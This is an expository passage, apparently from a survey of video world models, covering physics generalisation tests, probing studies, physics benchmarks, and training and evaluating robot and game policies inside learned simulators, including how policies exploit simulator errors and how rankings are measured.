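In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues built a two-dimensional simulator in which simple shapes obey known physical laws. They used it to make videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in a curve. For each kind of motion, they trained diffusion transformers with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. The models received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to determine the balls' speed, and generated the rest.

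For the ball at constant speed, the largest of these models had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range. This is nearly perfect, because measuring the speed in correct videos gives an error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, a medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

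Further experiments suggest that the models were imitating the closest training examples:

- **Missing speeds:** the team trained a model only on slow and fast balls. When the opening frames showed a medium speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model mostly filled it correctly.
- **Mirror images:** the team trained a model on fast balls moving right, plus mirror images of the same videos. A slow ball moving right then sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames.
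- **Colour and shape:** after training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases.

The models did better when familiar objects appeared in new combinations. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, giving 70 combinations. They reserved ten of these for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos broke physical laws.

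| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Model size also mattered. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations failed on 24% of the new ones.

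A model could succeed on new combinations whether it has learned the rules or only the appearance. A model that could only copy whole videos would fail, but one that reused small pieces of them, such as a ball bouncing off a bar, could assemble many new scenes. The failures outside the training range are harder to explain if the model has learned the rule that a ball keeps its speed, because that rule applies at any speed.

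These were small models trained from scratch on very simple scenes, and larger ones might do better. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on a commercial video generator, because they would need to know what is missing from its training data.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The model received only the planets' positions and predicted their next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

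According to Newton, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on examples of correct forces and asked it to predict others. This should have been easy if the model had already been using Newtonian mechanics to predict orbits, but its predictions were poor. Software that fits formulas to data found that, in one sample of solar systems, the predicted force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. It found a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. The same software recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

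Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well without learning the underlying rules. Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict the next move and trained them further to output the whole board. Their boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board, so the models had recovered enough of the board for their original task. A video model could likewise fail to learn any part of the world state that doesn't affect the next few frames.

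Part of the failure with orbits came from how Vafa and colleagues represented positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate labels, so the model had to learn from data which labels were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to make the model more stable. They also varied how many past positions the model could use.

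They then used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. In the table, 1 means a perfect estimate.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two, it seems to calculate the force, as Newton would. But the high score for force is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

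rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜΔt²

where r is the position and a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force for a planet of a given mass. A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two must therefore compute something equivalent to the force.

The models with a longer context also made more accurate predictions, so choosing a model by its accuracy would favour one that fits ellipses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces would work in situations very different from its training. A good test would be a comet moving too fast to stay in orbit, because its path is not an ellipse but the same law of gravity applies.

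### Physics benchmarks in 2026

Benchmarks for large video generators can't control what the models saw in training, so they test whether the physics is right, not whether the situation is new to the model. An early example, *WorldModelBench* (2025), gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, such as that objects don't float or pass through one another. A video of a ball falling at half the correct speed could still get full marks.

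Physics-IQ compares generated videos with real footage of 66 experiments, each filmed from three angles and carried out twice. The model receives the start of an experiment and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and real videos, and how closely the pixels match. The match between the two real takes sets the maximum score, because experiments don't repeat exactly.

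In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found problems in 57.6% of the benchmark's test cases. Some prompts were wrong or vague, and some footage contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these faults and changed the scoring so that every case counts equally. If the two real takes overlap by 0.6 on one measure and the generated video overlaps with the first take by 0.3, the model now gets 0.5 for that measure.

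The corrected benchmark reversed the order of 4 of the 15 pairs among six video generators. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and Rädsch and colleagues found that some of its earlier lead came from the unrelated movement. Small differences between models on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence about how well they handle physics.

A prompt can also state the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the prompt described the fall, rather than because the model computed the dynamics. Rädsch and colleagues therefore treat a prompt like an exam question, which should describe the set-up but not the outcome.

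Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, test physical relationships directly. Their 40 tasks range from pendulums to melting ice, and they chose relationships that software can check without knowing the scale of the scene. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v, under gravity g, reaches a height H and lands at a distance R:

H = v²/4g,  R = v²/g,  so H/R = 1/4

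Software tracks the ball and checks whether its peak height is a quarter of its range. Gravitational acceleration cancels out of this ratio, so a ball that falls as slowly as it would on the Moon can wrongly pass.

The best of eight video generators scored 57.76 out of 100. Up to 15 of the 100 points are for keeping objects consistent and visible, so if the best model earned all 15, it got about half of the 85 points for physics. Gao and colleagues limit the role of vision-language models as judges because they can be poor at physics. They cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about objects but 64.6% of questions about physics.

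None of the eight models is interactive. *SciWorldBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests video world models on scientific experiments. Interactive models need a harder test, because users can create situations that nobody has filmed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour, such as things generally falling, but don't enforce physical laws. Mixed scores are consistent with this conclusion but don't confirm it, since a model could get them either by partly learning the laws or by drawing on a limited stock of similar cases.

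### MIRA's internal physics

MIRA is a useful test case because Rocket League can supply the exact position and speed of the ball and every car. Hu and colleagues recorded these numbers but trained MIRA only on video and key presses. They then tried to recover the numbers from the model's internal values.

The researchers' main probe is a small network that estimates 50 numbers from MIRA's last layer, which give the position, orientation and velocity of the ball and the four cars. They trained the probe while MIRA processed real footage, then applied it while MIRA generated video from the starting point and actions of a real match. They report that the estimated positions followed those in the real match.

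The team used a linear probe to compare five model sizes. The probe's error for the ball's position fell steadily with model size, from about 21 metres (2,130 game units of one centimetre each) with 100 million parameters to 14 metres (1,448 units) with 5 billion. The pitch is roughly 82 by 102 metres, so always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 35 metres if the ball were equally likely to be anywhere. The largest model therefore contains information about the ball's position, but a linear probe can recover it only roughly.

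The probe's results improved most between 100 million and 300 million parameters. Image quality improved most up to 1 billion, and the models with 2.5 billion and 5 billion parameters were about equally good. All five models trained on the same data, so a larger dataset might have given the biggest models more of an advantage.

The paper's introduction describes varying the training data from 100 to 10,000 hours, but every model in the controlled comparison had the same computing budget, so none saw more than about 2,000 different hours. Training on more varied recordings kept improving the response to controls after image quality had levelled off. This suggests that the model was learning more about what actions do, as the first reading predicts. The second reading more easily explains why the model was weak with rare actions, since it had fewer similar cases to draw on. The correlation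 between an action's score and its frequency in the training data was 0.82.

### Why readable physics may go unused

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In the orbit experiment, a probe could read the force fairly well even from the models that seemed to fit ellipses. On a circular orbit, a probe can do this even if the network has not learned the law of gravity. The force always points from the planet to the sun and has the same strength, so it is a fixed multiple of the planet's position. A linear probe can therefore read the force from any network that stores the position in a simple form.

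To draw the ball, MIRA must represent where it is, so being able to read the ball's position from the model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses physics to predict where the ball will go next. Vafa and colleagues add that a network may contain several readable descriptions of the state, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the network relies on.

Researchers could run a stronger test by changing the network's internal values until the probe's estimate of the ball's position moved two metres to the left. If the next frames showed the ball there and cars bounced off it, the model would be using the position information that the probe reads. Researchers could also train a probe on the encoder's latents alone to find out how much information about the physics MIRA's own predictions add.

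### Still cars and a restless ball

MIRA shows several abilities that Hu and colleagues didn't train directly. It works with human players, who press keys more slowly and less regularly than the bots it learned from. It also displays the "thirty seconds remaining" message when the on-screen match clock reaches thirty seconds, even if that clock is wrong. The model has evidently learned to connect the message to the displayed time, although it can't reliably count seconds.

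When every car in MIRA is standing still, the cars stay where they are. Hu and colleagues say this situation never occurs in the training data, and they put particular weight on the result as evidence that the model has captured the game's dynamics. But their recordings include the countdowns before kickoff, when the cars wait in place, so the model has probably seen stationary cars, though not in the middle of play.

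The untouched ball that starts rolling, mentioned earlier, is a clear counterexample. If MIRA had learned a general rule that objects move only when pushed, it would keep both the cars and the ball still. It seems instead to have learned separate regularities for different objects and situations, much as the orbit model's predictions implied a different law of gravity for each sample. Single-player versions of MIRA also sometimes merged a car into the ball, which the game's rules never allow.

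The failures don't show that MIRA only copies its training recordings. It handles many fast collisions in combinations that are unlikely to match any recording exactly. Because Hu and colleagues released their data and code, other researchers could test MIRA as Kang and colleagues tested their models. They could remove every clip in which the ball exceeds a certain speed, retrain the model, and check whether it handles faster balls correctly.

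### Should a model predict pixels or features?

Yann LeCun argues that predicting pixels is the wrong training task, because a model uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details. For example, a ball 20 pixels wide covers only about 0.2% of a frame of 288 by 512 pixels. Drawing the ball in the wrong place barely changes the average pixel error, while errors in the texture of the grass may affect most of the picture. V-JEPA, the video version of LeCun's architecture, therefore predicts abstract features of the missing parts of a video.

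Its successor, V-JEPA 2 (2025), is the main evidence for this approach. Its developers say it supports understanding, prediction and planning, and a version for robots also takes actions as input. Later studies used V-JEPA 2 to improve the physics in generated videos, in one case by using it as a reward signal. This suggests that its features contain useful information about physics. It also suggests that the two approaches can work together, since the video generators still produced the videos.

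Developers of generative models can reply that their models no longer need to predict pixels directly. Hu and colleagues compared three versions of MIRA, each trained for the same total number of steps. The last column gives the action-probe ratio described earlier, where 1 is ideal.

| What the model predicts | FID (lower is better) | Recovery of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Latents based on DINOv3 | 10.7 | 0.91 |
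| Pixels | 104.9 | 0.61 |
| Pixels, with a method designed for them | 81.0 | 0.49 |

These results support LeCun's criticism of predicting pixels, but they don't count against generating pictures, which MIRA also does. The encoder trained from scratch, described earlier, also supports this criticism. It preserved pixels more accurately than the DINOv3-based encoder but led to an FID of 22.5, about twice as high. The comparison somewhat favours latents, because the number of training steps doesn't include DINOv3's earlier training on other images.

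Another reply is that small details can matter. In one of Kang and colleagues' simulations, a difference of about a pixel determined whether a ball fitted through a gap. Features that leave out fine detail could miss this difference, and it isn't always possible to predict which details will matter.

Generated video is also easier to check than predicted features, which can only be checked with a probe or another trained component. Gao and colleagues can measure a ball's path in any model's video.

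Changing what a model predicts may not be enough to make it learn rules. The orbit model in Vafa and colleagues' experiment predicted only the positions of planets, not visual details such as grass or leaves, and it still didn't learn the law of gravity.

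## Do skills learned or measured in a generated world carry over outside it?

A world model that simulates physics imperfectly can still be useful to an agent. A robot can practise opening a drawer in a world model as long as the same movements would open a real drawer. Developers train policies inside world models and also test finished policies there to save time on real robots. Training is the more demanding use because the policy keeps adapting to whatever the model rewards, even when the reward results from an error in the model.

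### Practice inside the model

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, train a policy that receives a camera picture and a written instruction and outputs movements of a robot arm. The training loop has six steps:

1. The software supplies a picture of the robot's workspace and an instruction, such as putting an eggplant in a sink.
2. The policy chooses a movement.
3. The world model generates the picture that should follow.
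4. The policy responds to that picture, and the exchange continues for up to 40 steps.
5. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, looks at the result and gives a reward of 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
6. After eight attempts at the same task, the software makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

More unusual results lead to larger adjustments. The software subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success gets a weight of +1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the software discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

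This loop doesn't move a real robot arm, so a failed attempt doesn't break anything. The policy can start practising from any picture that resembles the world model's training data.

### From prediction error to value error

The value of a policy is the reward it can expect, which in this case is its success rate. Let ρ be the success rate in reality and ρ̂ the rate inside the model. Let ε be the largest difference, at any step, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any outcome, after the same past and the same action. For an attempt of H steps,

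|ρ̂ − ρ| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

This is a simple form of the simulation lemma, which goes back to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. At each step, we can pair real outcomes with generated ones so that the two differ with probability at most ε. Two whole attempts then differ with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which also bounds the probability that they end differently.

Over 40 steps, the model's success rate can be wrong by at most 4 percentage points if ε is 0.1%, and by at most 33 if ε is 1%. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 24,000 actions. Over that many steps, even an ε of 0.1% gives a bound of nearly 100 points, which is too loose to be useful.

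Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound, because most mistakes don't affect whether the task succeeds. No video model matches reality pixel for pixel, so ε is useful only if it refers to details that matter to the policy and the reward. The judge's mistakes add to the model's errors. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), GPT-4o failed to recognise about 19% of the successes in real robot videos.

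The bound also requires the model's error to stay within ε in every situation the policy reaches. Developers usually measure this error on recordings of competent operators. A policy in training does things those operators never did, so a low error on the recordings doesn't show that the error is low in those cases.

### How policies exploit mistakes

Suppose 100 policies all succeed half the time in reality, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically 10 percentage points in either direction. The estimates are correct on average, but the policy with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 75% of the time, because it has the largest error in its favor. Training also searches for the policy that scores highest in the model, but over far more than 100 policies, so it can produce a large overestimate even when the model's errors average out to zero.

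David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in 2018. They trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a learned version of a Doom level, and it found a way of moving that stopped the generated monsters from shooting. The controller scored about 2,100 in the model and about 190 in the real game, no better than random play. When they made the model's predictions more random, the trick became unreliable. The controller's score fell to about 900 in the model but rose to about 1,100 in the real game.

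In a video model, the equivalent might be an object that jumps into the gripper or vanishes. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange disappearing as a robot handles it. Sharma and colleagues list exploitation of hallucinated physics as a risk of their own method. PROWL, described earlier, rewards an agent for finding such errors so that developers can correct them.

Developers can limit exploitation in several ways. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent by Hafner and colleagues, starts its imagined play from recorded situations, and its training penalizes it for straying from a frozen copy of a policy that imitates human players. This keeps the agent in situations similar to those in the model's training data, but makes very different strategies harder to discover.

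Hafner and colleagues also try to keep the world model from predicting success too often. They train the policy to imitate selected stretches of play in which players achieved something useful, but they train the world model only on an ordinary mix of play. They also leave the current task out of the world model's input. If the input included the goal of finding diamonds, the model could make diamonds more likely to appear, much as the driving model in the earlier example made walls appear when someone braked.

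The most direct remedy is to correct the world model with real-world data. Sharma and colleagues recorded about 100 attempts by their policy at each of four tasks on the real robot, then trained the world model further on them. Training the policy further in the corrected model raised its success at closing a drawer from 62% to 95%.

### Dreamer 4's item chain

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not interact with the game until its final test. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and to predict rewards, using the recordings' logs of events such as mining iron. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions. A separate value predictor estimated the rewards that would come after each imagined stretch, so a stretch didn't have to last until Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond.

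The test was 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft, each starting with no items in a new random world. The table gives the percentage of games in which an agent obtained each item. The first three agents only imitate people, but they start from different networks. Gemma 3 is a vision-language model from Google.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
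|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns show the effect of practice, since both agents use the same world model. Practice made no difference to the early items, which the imitator already obtained almost every time. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Only the agent that practiced obtained diamonds, in seven of 1,000 games.

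An even larger gain for the iron pickaxe came before any practice. A network trained by imitation from scratch succeeded 0.6% of the time, while one that had already learned to predict Minecraft video succeeded 16.9% of the time. Much of Dreamer 4's skill therefore comes from what the network learned about the game by predicting it, rather than from practice inside the model.

Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed list of sub-tasks during the test, beginning with getting ten logs and twenty planks. The result therefore shows that it could carry out a long plan, but not that it could make one.

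Earlier agents had found diamonds by practising in the real game. VPT needed 194,000 hours of such practice and Dreamer 3 about 1,400, although Dreamer 3 had simplified controls for crafting. Dreamer 3 is one of the compact-state models introduced at the beginning. Its small recurrent network runs quickly but, according to Hafner and colleagues, is hard to scale to varied data. Dreamer 3 remains a strong alternative where real practice is easy to get, as in a game. Dreamer 4's approach is more valuable for a robot that could break something while it learns.

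Agents usually use JEPA models to plan as they act, rather than to train a policy in advance. At each moment, the robot version of V-JEPA 2 predicts the results of many possible action sequences and chooses the one whose predicted features come closest to those of a goal picture. This kind of search can exploit a model's errors too.

### Robots that practised in generated worlds

Sharma and colleagues' experiment is especially useful because it compares practice in a learned world with both imitation alone and practice in a conventional simulator. All the policies started from the same network, which had been trained to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. One then practised in the world model, and another in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of the same type of robot. A third generated attempts in the world model and imitated those the judge rated as successful. The table shows success rates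 on a real robot, with 50 trials per task.

| Task | Imitation alone | Imitation plus generated successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 29% | 29% | 45% | 68% |

Practice in the world model beat imitation alone by 39 points on average. The paper's headline figure, an 18-fold improvement, comes from the sink task, where the starting policy almost always failed. The gain over the conventional simulator was about 23 points, though the simulator did better at closing the drawer.

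SIMPLER had one advantage in this comparison, because its policy practised in digital copies of the four test scenes, while the world model's policy did not practise these tasks at all. The rewards also differed. In SIMPLER, the starting policy completed most tasks so rarely that it learned little from an all-or-nothing reward, so Sharma and colleagues gave it partial credit for progress. Some of the 23 points may come from that choice. The published margins of error cover repeated trials of the same policies, not repeated training runs, whose results might vary.

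In the second column, the policy that copied generated successes gained nothing on average, although it used the same world model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that copying is more vulnerable to successes that the model hallucinated or the judge wrongly accepted.

Copying worked much better in *BWM*, the robot-arm simulator described earlier. *BWM* trained a policy on 50 real recordings for each of six tasks, such as folding a towel and stacking cups, then trained new versions with 40 generated recordings added. Each version attempted each task 25 times on a real robot.

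| Training recordings | Average success |
|---|---|
| Real only | 50.7% |
| Real and WorldGym | 46.7% |
| Real and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 52.0% |
| Real and Ctrl-World | 53.3% |
| Real and BWM | 71.0% |

BWM's 20-point gain is too large to be chance. The three other world models changed the result by no more than four points, which could easily be chance. (One of BWM's six task scores, 58%, is impossible with 25 attempts, but correcting it would barely change the average.) The experiment measures the gain over imitating a small number of recordings. It does not include a policy trained on 40 more real recordings or on data from a conventional simulator, so either might have done as well.

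Besides *BWM* and *World-Gymnast*, at least three other systems have been used to train policies that were then tested on real robots. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) lists World4RL, World-Env and RISE, whose developers trained policies with the help of a world model and measured the policies' success on hardware. It also finds that papers in this area vary in how directly they test whether a world model helps an agent make decisions.

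### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

Genie 3 offers far more varied places to practise than a model of one robot's table. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) placed an agent based on Google's Gemini model in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It had learned from conventional games and research environments, yet it could navigate to places in photorealistic generated streets and landscapes.

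The team then let the agent practise in generated urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A separate Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on these attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes that it had not practised in, such as walking to a red mushroom.

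This is transfer from some generated worlds to others. If Genie 3 has the same fault in cities and forests, such as a delay between a key press and a turn, the agent could have improved its scores in both by adapting to that fault. The scores also come from a model related to the agent, so the two may make similar mistakes about what counts as success, although the team adjusted the scoring to match human preferences.

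In a separate experiment, SIMA 2 improved by the same method inside ASKA, a conventional game it had not previously trained on, until it could build a shelter within an hour. This shows the method can work in a world with reliable rules. The missing experiment is to have SIMA 2 practice in Genie 3 and then test it in ASKA.

### Scores that are wrong but in the right order

Testing a finished policy is an easier task for a world model. A developer with four versions of a policy may only need to know which is best. Suppose the real success rates and the world model's estimates are as follows.

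| Policy | Real robot | World model | World model, if it misjudges A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 85% | 85% |
| D | 60% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle column, every estimate is too high, by 40 points on average, but the order is right. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

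Here x stands for the real rates, y for the estimates, and a bar for an average. The top of the fraction is 950, and the bottom is √(1,300 × 750), or about 987, so r = 0.96. Adding 40 points to every estimate would not change r.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures only whether the model ranks the policies in the right order. Each policy is compared with the others that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, and the largest real gap is recorded. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies. In the middle column, every policy is in the right order, so MMRV is 0. In the last column, policy A exploits a flaw in the model and appears to be the best. The correlation falls to −0.07, and MMRV rises to (50 + 20 + 30 + 50) / 4 = 37.5 points, or 0.375.

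A developer could safely use the middle column to choose policy D, but one who used it to find policies that work at least 80% of the time would wrongly approve both C and D.

### WorldGym and the Veo simulator

Quevedo and colleagues compared the method now called WorldGym with a conventional simulator, not a real robot, and found that some of its estimates were too low and others too high. For the policy that had supplied some of the world model's training data, the estimates were too low on all four groups of tasks, for example 56% instead of 72%. The researchers then made the policy worse by adding random noise to its actions.

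| Noise added | Conventional simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

All three estimates are much too high, but their order is correct, and Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the method preserves rankings. It does so within each experiment but not across experiments. If the four groups of tasks count equally, the original policy averaged 67% in the conventional simulator and 42% in the world model. A policy that nearly always fails therefore scored higher in the world model, at 50%, than one that usually succeeds. The margins of error are wide enough that the two scores could be equal, but even a tie would miss a 58-point difference between the policies. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank policies in this way when one reaches new situations or exploits a flaw.

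A larger study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras around a two-armed robot would see, given the arms' planned positions. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real-robot trials of eight policies on five tasks. People judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The simulator ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

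The team then used image-editing software to add toys, coloured cloths behind the objects or unfamiliar things to pick up, and recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and MMRV was 0.06. Policies were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because they all did badly.

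The Gemini Robotics Team also searched for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the generated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team staged the scenes with props. But the simulator has trouble with small objects and contact, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else.

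### Why failures belong in the training data

Robot recordings mostly show people doing tasks correctly. A world model trained on a hundred recordings of a ball rolling into a box, and none of a miss, will tend to generate the ball going in whatever the arm does. The BWM paper tested this by training one version of its simulator on successful recordings only and another on both successes and failures. It ran the same fixed policy 25 times per task in each version and compared the results with the real robot's.

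| Evaluator | Average success | Pushing a ball into a box | Average error per task | Correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 51% | 32% | – | – |
| Ctrl-World | 79% | 80% | 28 points | 0.19 |
| BWM, successes only | 87% | 96% | 37 points | 0.16 |
| BWM, with failures | 59% | 36% | 15 points | 0.91 |

Adding failures removed most of the optimistic bias. The remaining error is close to the smallest this test could show, because with 25 attempts on each side, two identical robots would differ by about 11 points per task by chance alone.

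The correlation of 0.91 is across six tasks for one policy, so it shows that BWM can predict which tasks are hard, but it doesn't test whether BWM can predict which of several policies is best. BWM's ranking of policies was tested separately against a conventional simulator, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.99 for Ctrl-World. The five policies in that test had trained on between 10% and 100% of the same data, which probably made them easy to tell apart. Choosing between two nearly equal versions of a policy, as developers often must, is harder.

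*GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models on eight tasks in more than 324,000 generated attempts. It found that reliability depends on the mix of training data, how the model represents actions, its memory and the choice of measure. The paper's own model, trained on over 12,000 hours of data, beat strong alternatives by 14.9% on the main measure of agreement with real results.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's test with three policies, 17 tasks and five world models, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It calculated agreement with real success rates separately for each policy and over all 51 combinations of policy and task. A world model could do well on both measures by separating easy tasks from hard ones, even if, within each task, it gave all three policies the same score. Developers choosing a policy therefore also need a comparison of the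 policies within each task.

### Waymo's simulator

In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3. The simulator generates the data that a car's cameras and lidar (a laser distance sensor) would record, including in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. The announcement included example scenes but no figures for how often a car behaves the same way in the simulator as on the road.

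Waymo could produce such figures fairly easily for ordinary traffic. It could start the simulator from recorded drives and compare the software's decisions, such as when to brake, with those it made on the road. The simulator is most useful for events like a tornado or an animal on a motorway, but its accuracy is hardest to check there because few or no recordings exist.

A hybrid design reduces the number of things a generated world has to get right. Wu and colleagues describe OmniDreams, which generates a car's sensor data inside a conventional simulator called AlpaSim. AlpaSim calculates the traffic and the physics, so errors in the learned part can make a lorry look wrong but can't make it pass through a wall.

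### Can anyone check a generated world?

A conventional simulator records whether a drawer is open. In a generated world, the drawer appears only in video, so a person or a vision-language model has to judge whether it opened, and neither can tell from the video whether a real drawer would have opened too. Critics can therefore object that a generated world has no ground truth and that a high score in it means nothing by itself.

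The usual response is to check a sample of the generated results against real trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 generated attempts. The developers pick 100 of the starting scenes at random and repeat them on the robot. In those scenes, the model predicted 78 successes and the robot succeeded in 52. The model overestimated the success rate by 26 points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 26 = 54%.

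This correction removes the bias, but it may save little work. If the model and the robot disagreed in 30 of the 100 scenes, the margin of error on the corrected estimate is about 9 points, compared with 10 from the 100 real trials alone. If they had disagreed in only five, the margin would be about 4 points, which would otherwise take several hundred real trials. A world model is therefore most useful as a test when it predicts the result in each scene correctly, and papers that report only average success rates don't show whether it does.

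A sample is also evidence only about the policy and the kinds of scene it covers. If the policy then trains further in the same model, it may learn to exploit a flaw that the first check could not have revealed, so the developers have to check again.

The objection is weaker when the aim is to find failures. A single real trial can confirm that the robot shuts a laptop on scissors, even if the simulator that suggested this failure is unreliable. When the simulator finds no failures, one real trial isn't enough to confirm the result. A robot may have avoided touching a hand in 10,000 generated scenes because the model drew hands moving out of the robot's way.

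### Several agents learning together

Hu and colleagues argue that training several agents together requires a model that takes every agent's actions as input. In self-play, for example, a policy improves by competing against copies of itself. A single-player model can't support this because it generates the other players' actions itself.

MIRA and several of the other shared worlds described earlier meet this requirement, but the published work on them doesn't report any agents that learned together inside the model and then did better in the real game. The results for Dreamer 4, World-Gymnast and SIMA 2 all concern one learner at a time.

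Several agents learning together would probably find a model's flaws faster than one. Each new tactic pushes the other agents into situations further from the recordings the model learned from, which in MIRA's case show four copies of a single bot. Two cooperating agents could learn to exploit a flaw that rewards both. In a competition, if the model tended to favour one player when actions conflict, that player would learn to seek conflicts and the other to avoid them, and neither habit would help in a fair game.

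Rocket League would make a good first test because the original game is available for comparison. Researchers could train cars by self-play inside MIRA, then enter them in matches in the original game against Nexto, the bot that supplied MIRA's recordings. Cars trained only to imitate Nexto would be the baseline.

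## What would show that learned worlds are nearing a general capability threshold?

If agents trained in MIRA beat Nexto, that would show that a world model can train good players for one game. To reach a general capability threshold, one learned model would have to stand in for many environments that its developers did not build it for. Researchers have not agreed on where that threshold lies or how to measure it.

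*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. A Predictor gets the next step right. A Simulator chains many steps into a future that remains usable throughout, responds in the right direction when an action changes, and obeys the laws of its domain. An Evolver revises itself when its predictions keep failing. A model can meet any one of the Simulator's three conditions and fail the others. The definitions don't fix the number of steps, the number of errors allowed or the range of environments, so two people could accept them and still disagree about whether Genie 4 qualifies as a Simulator.

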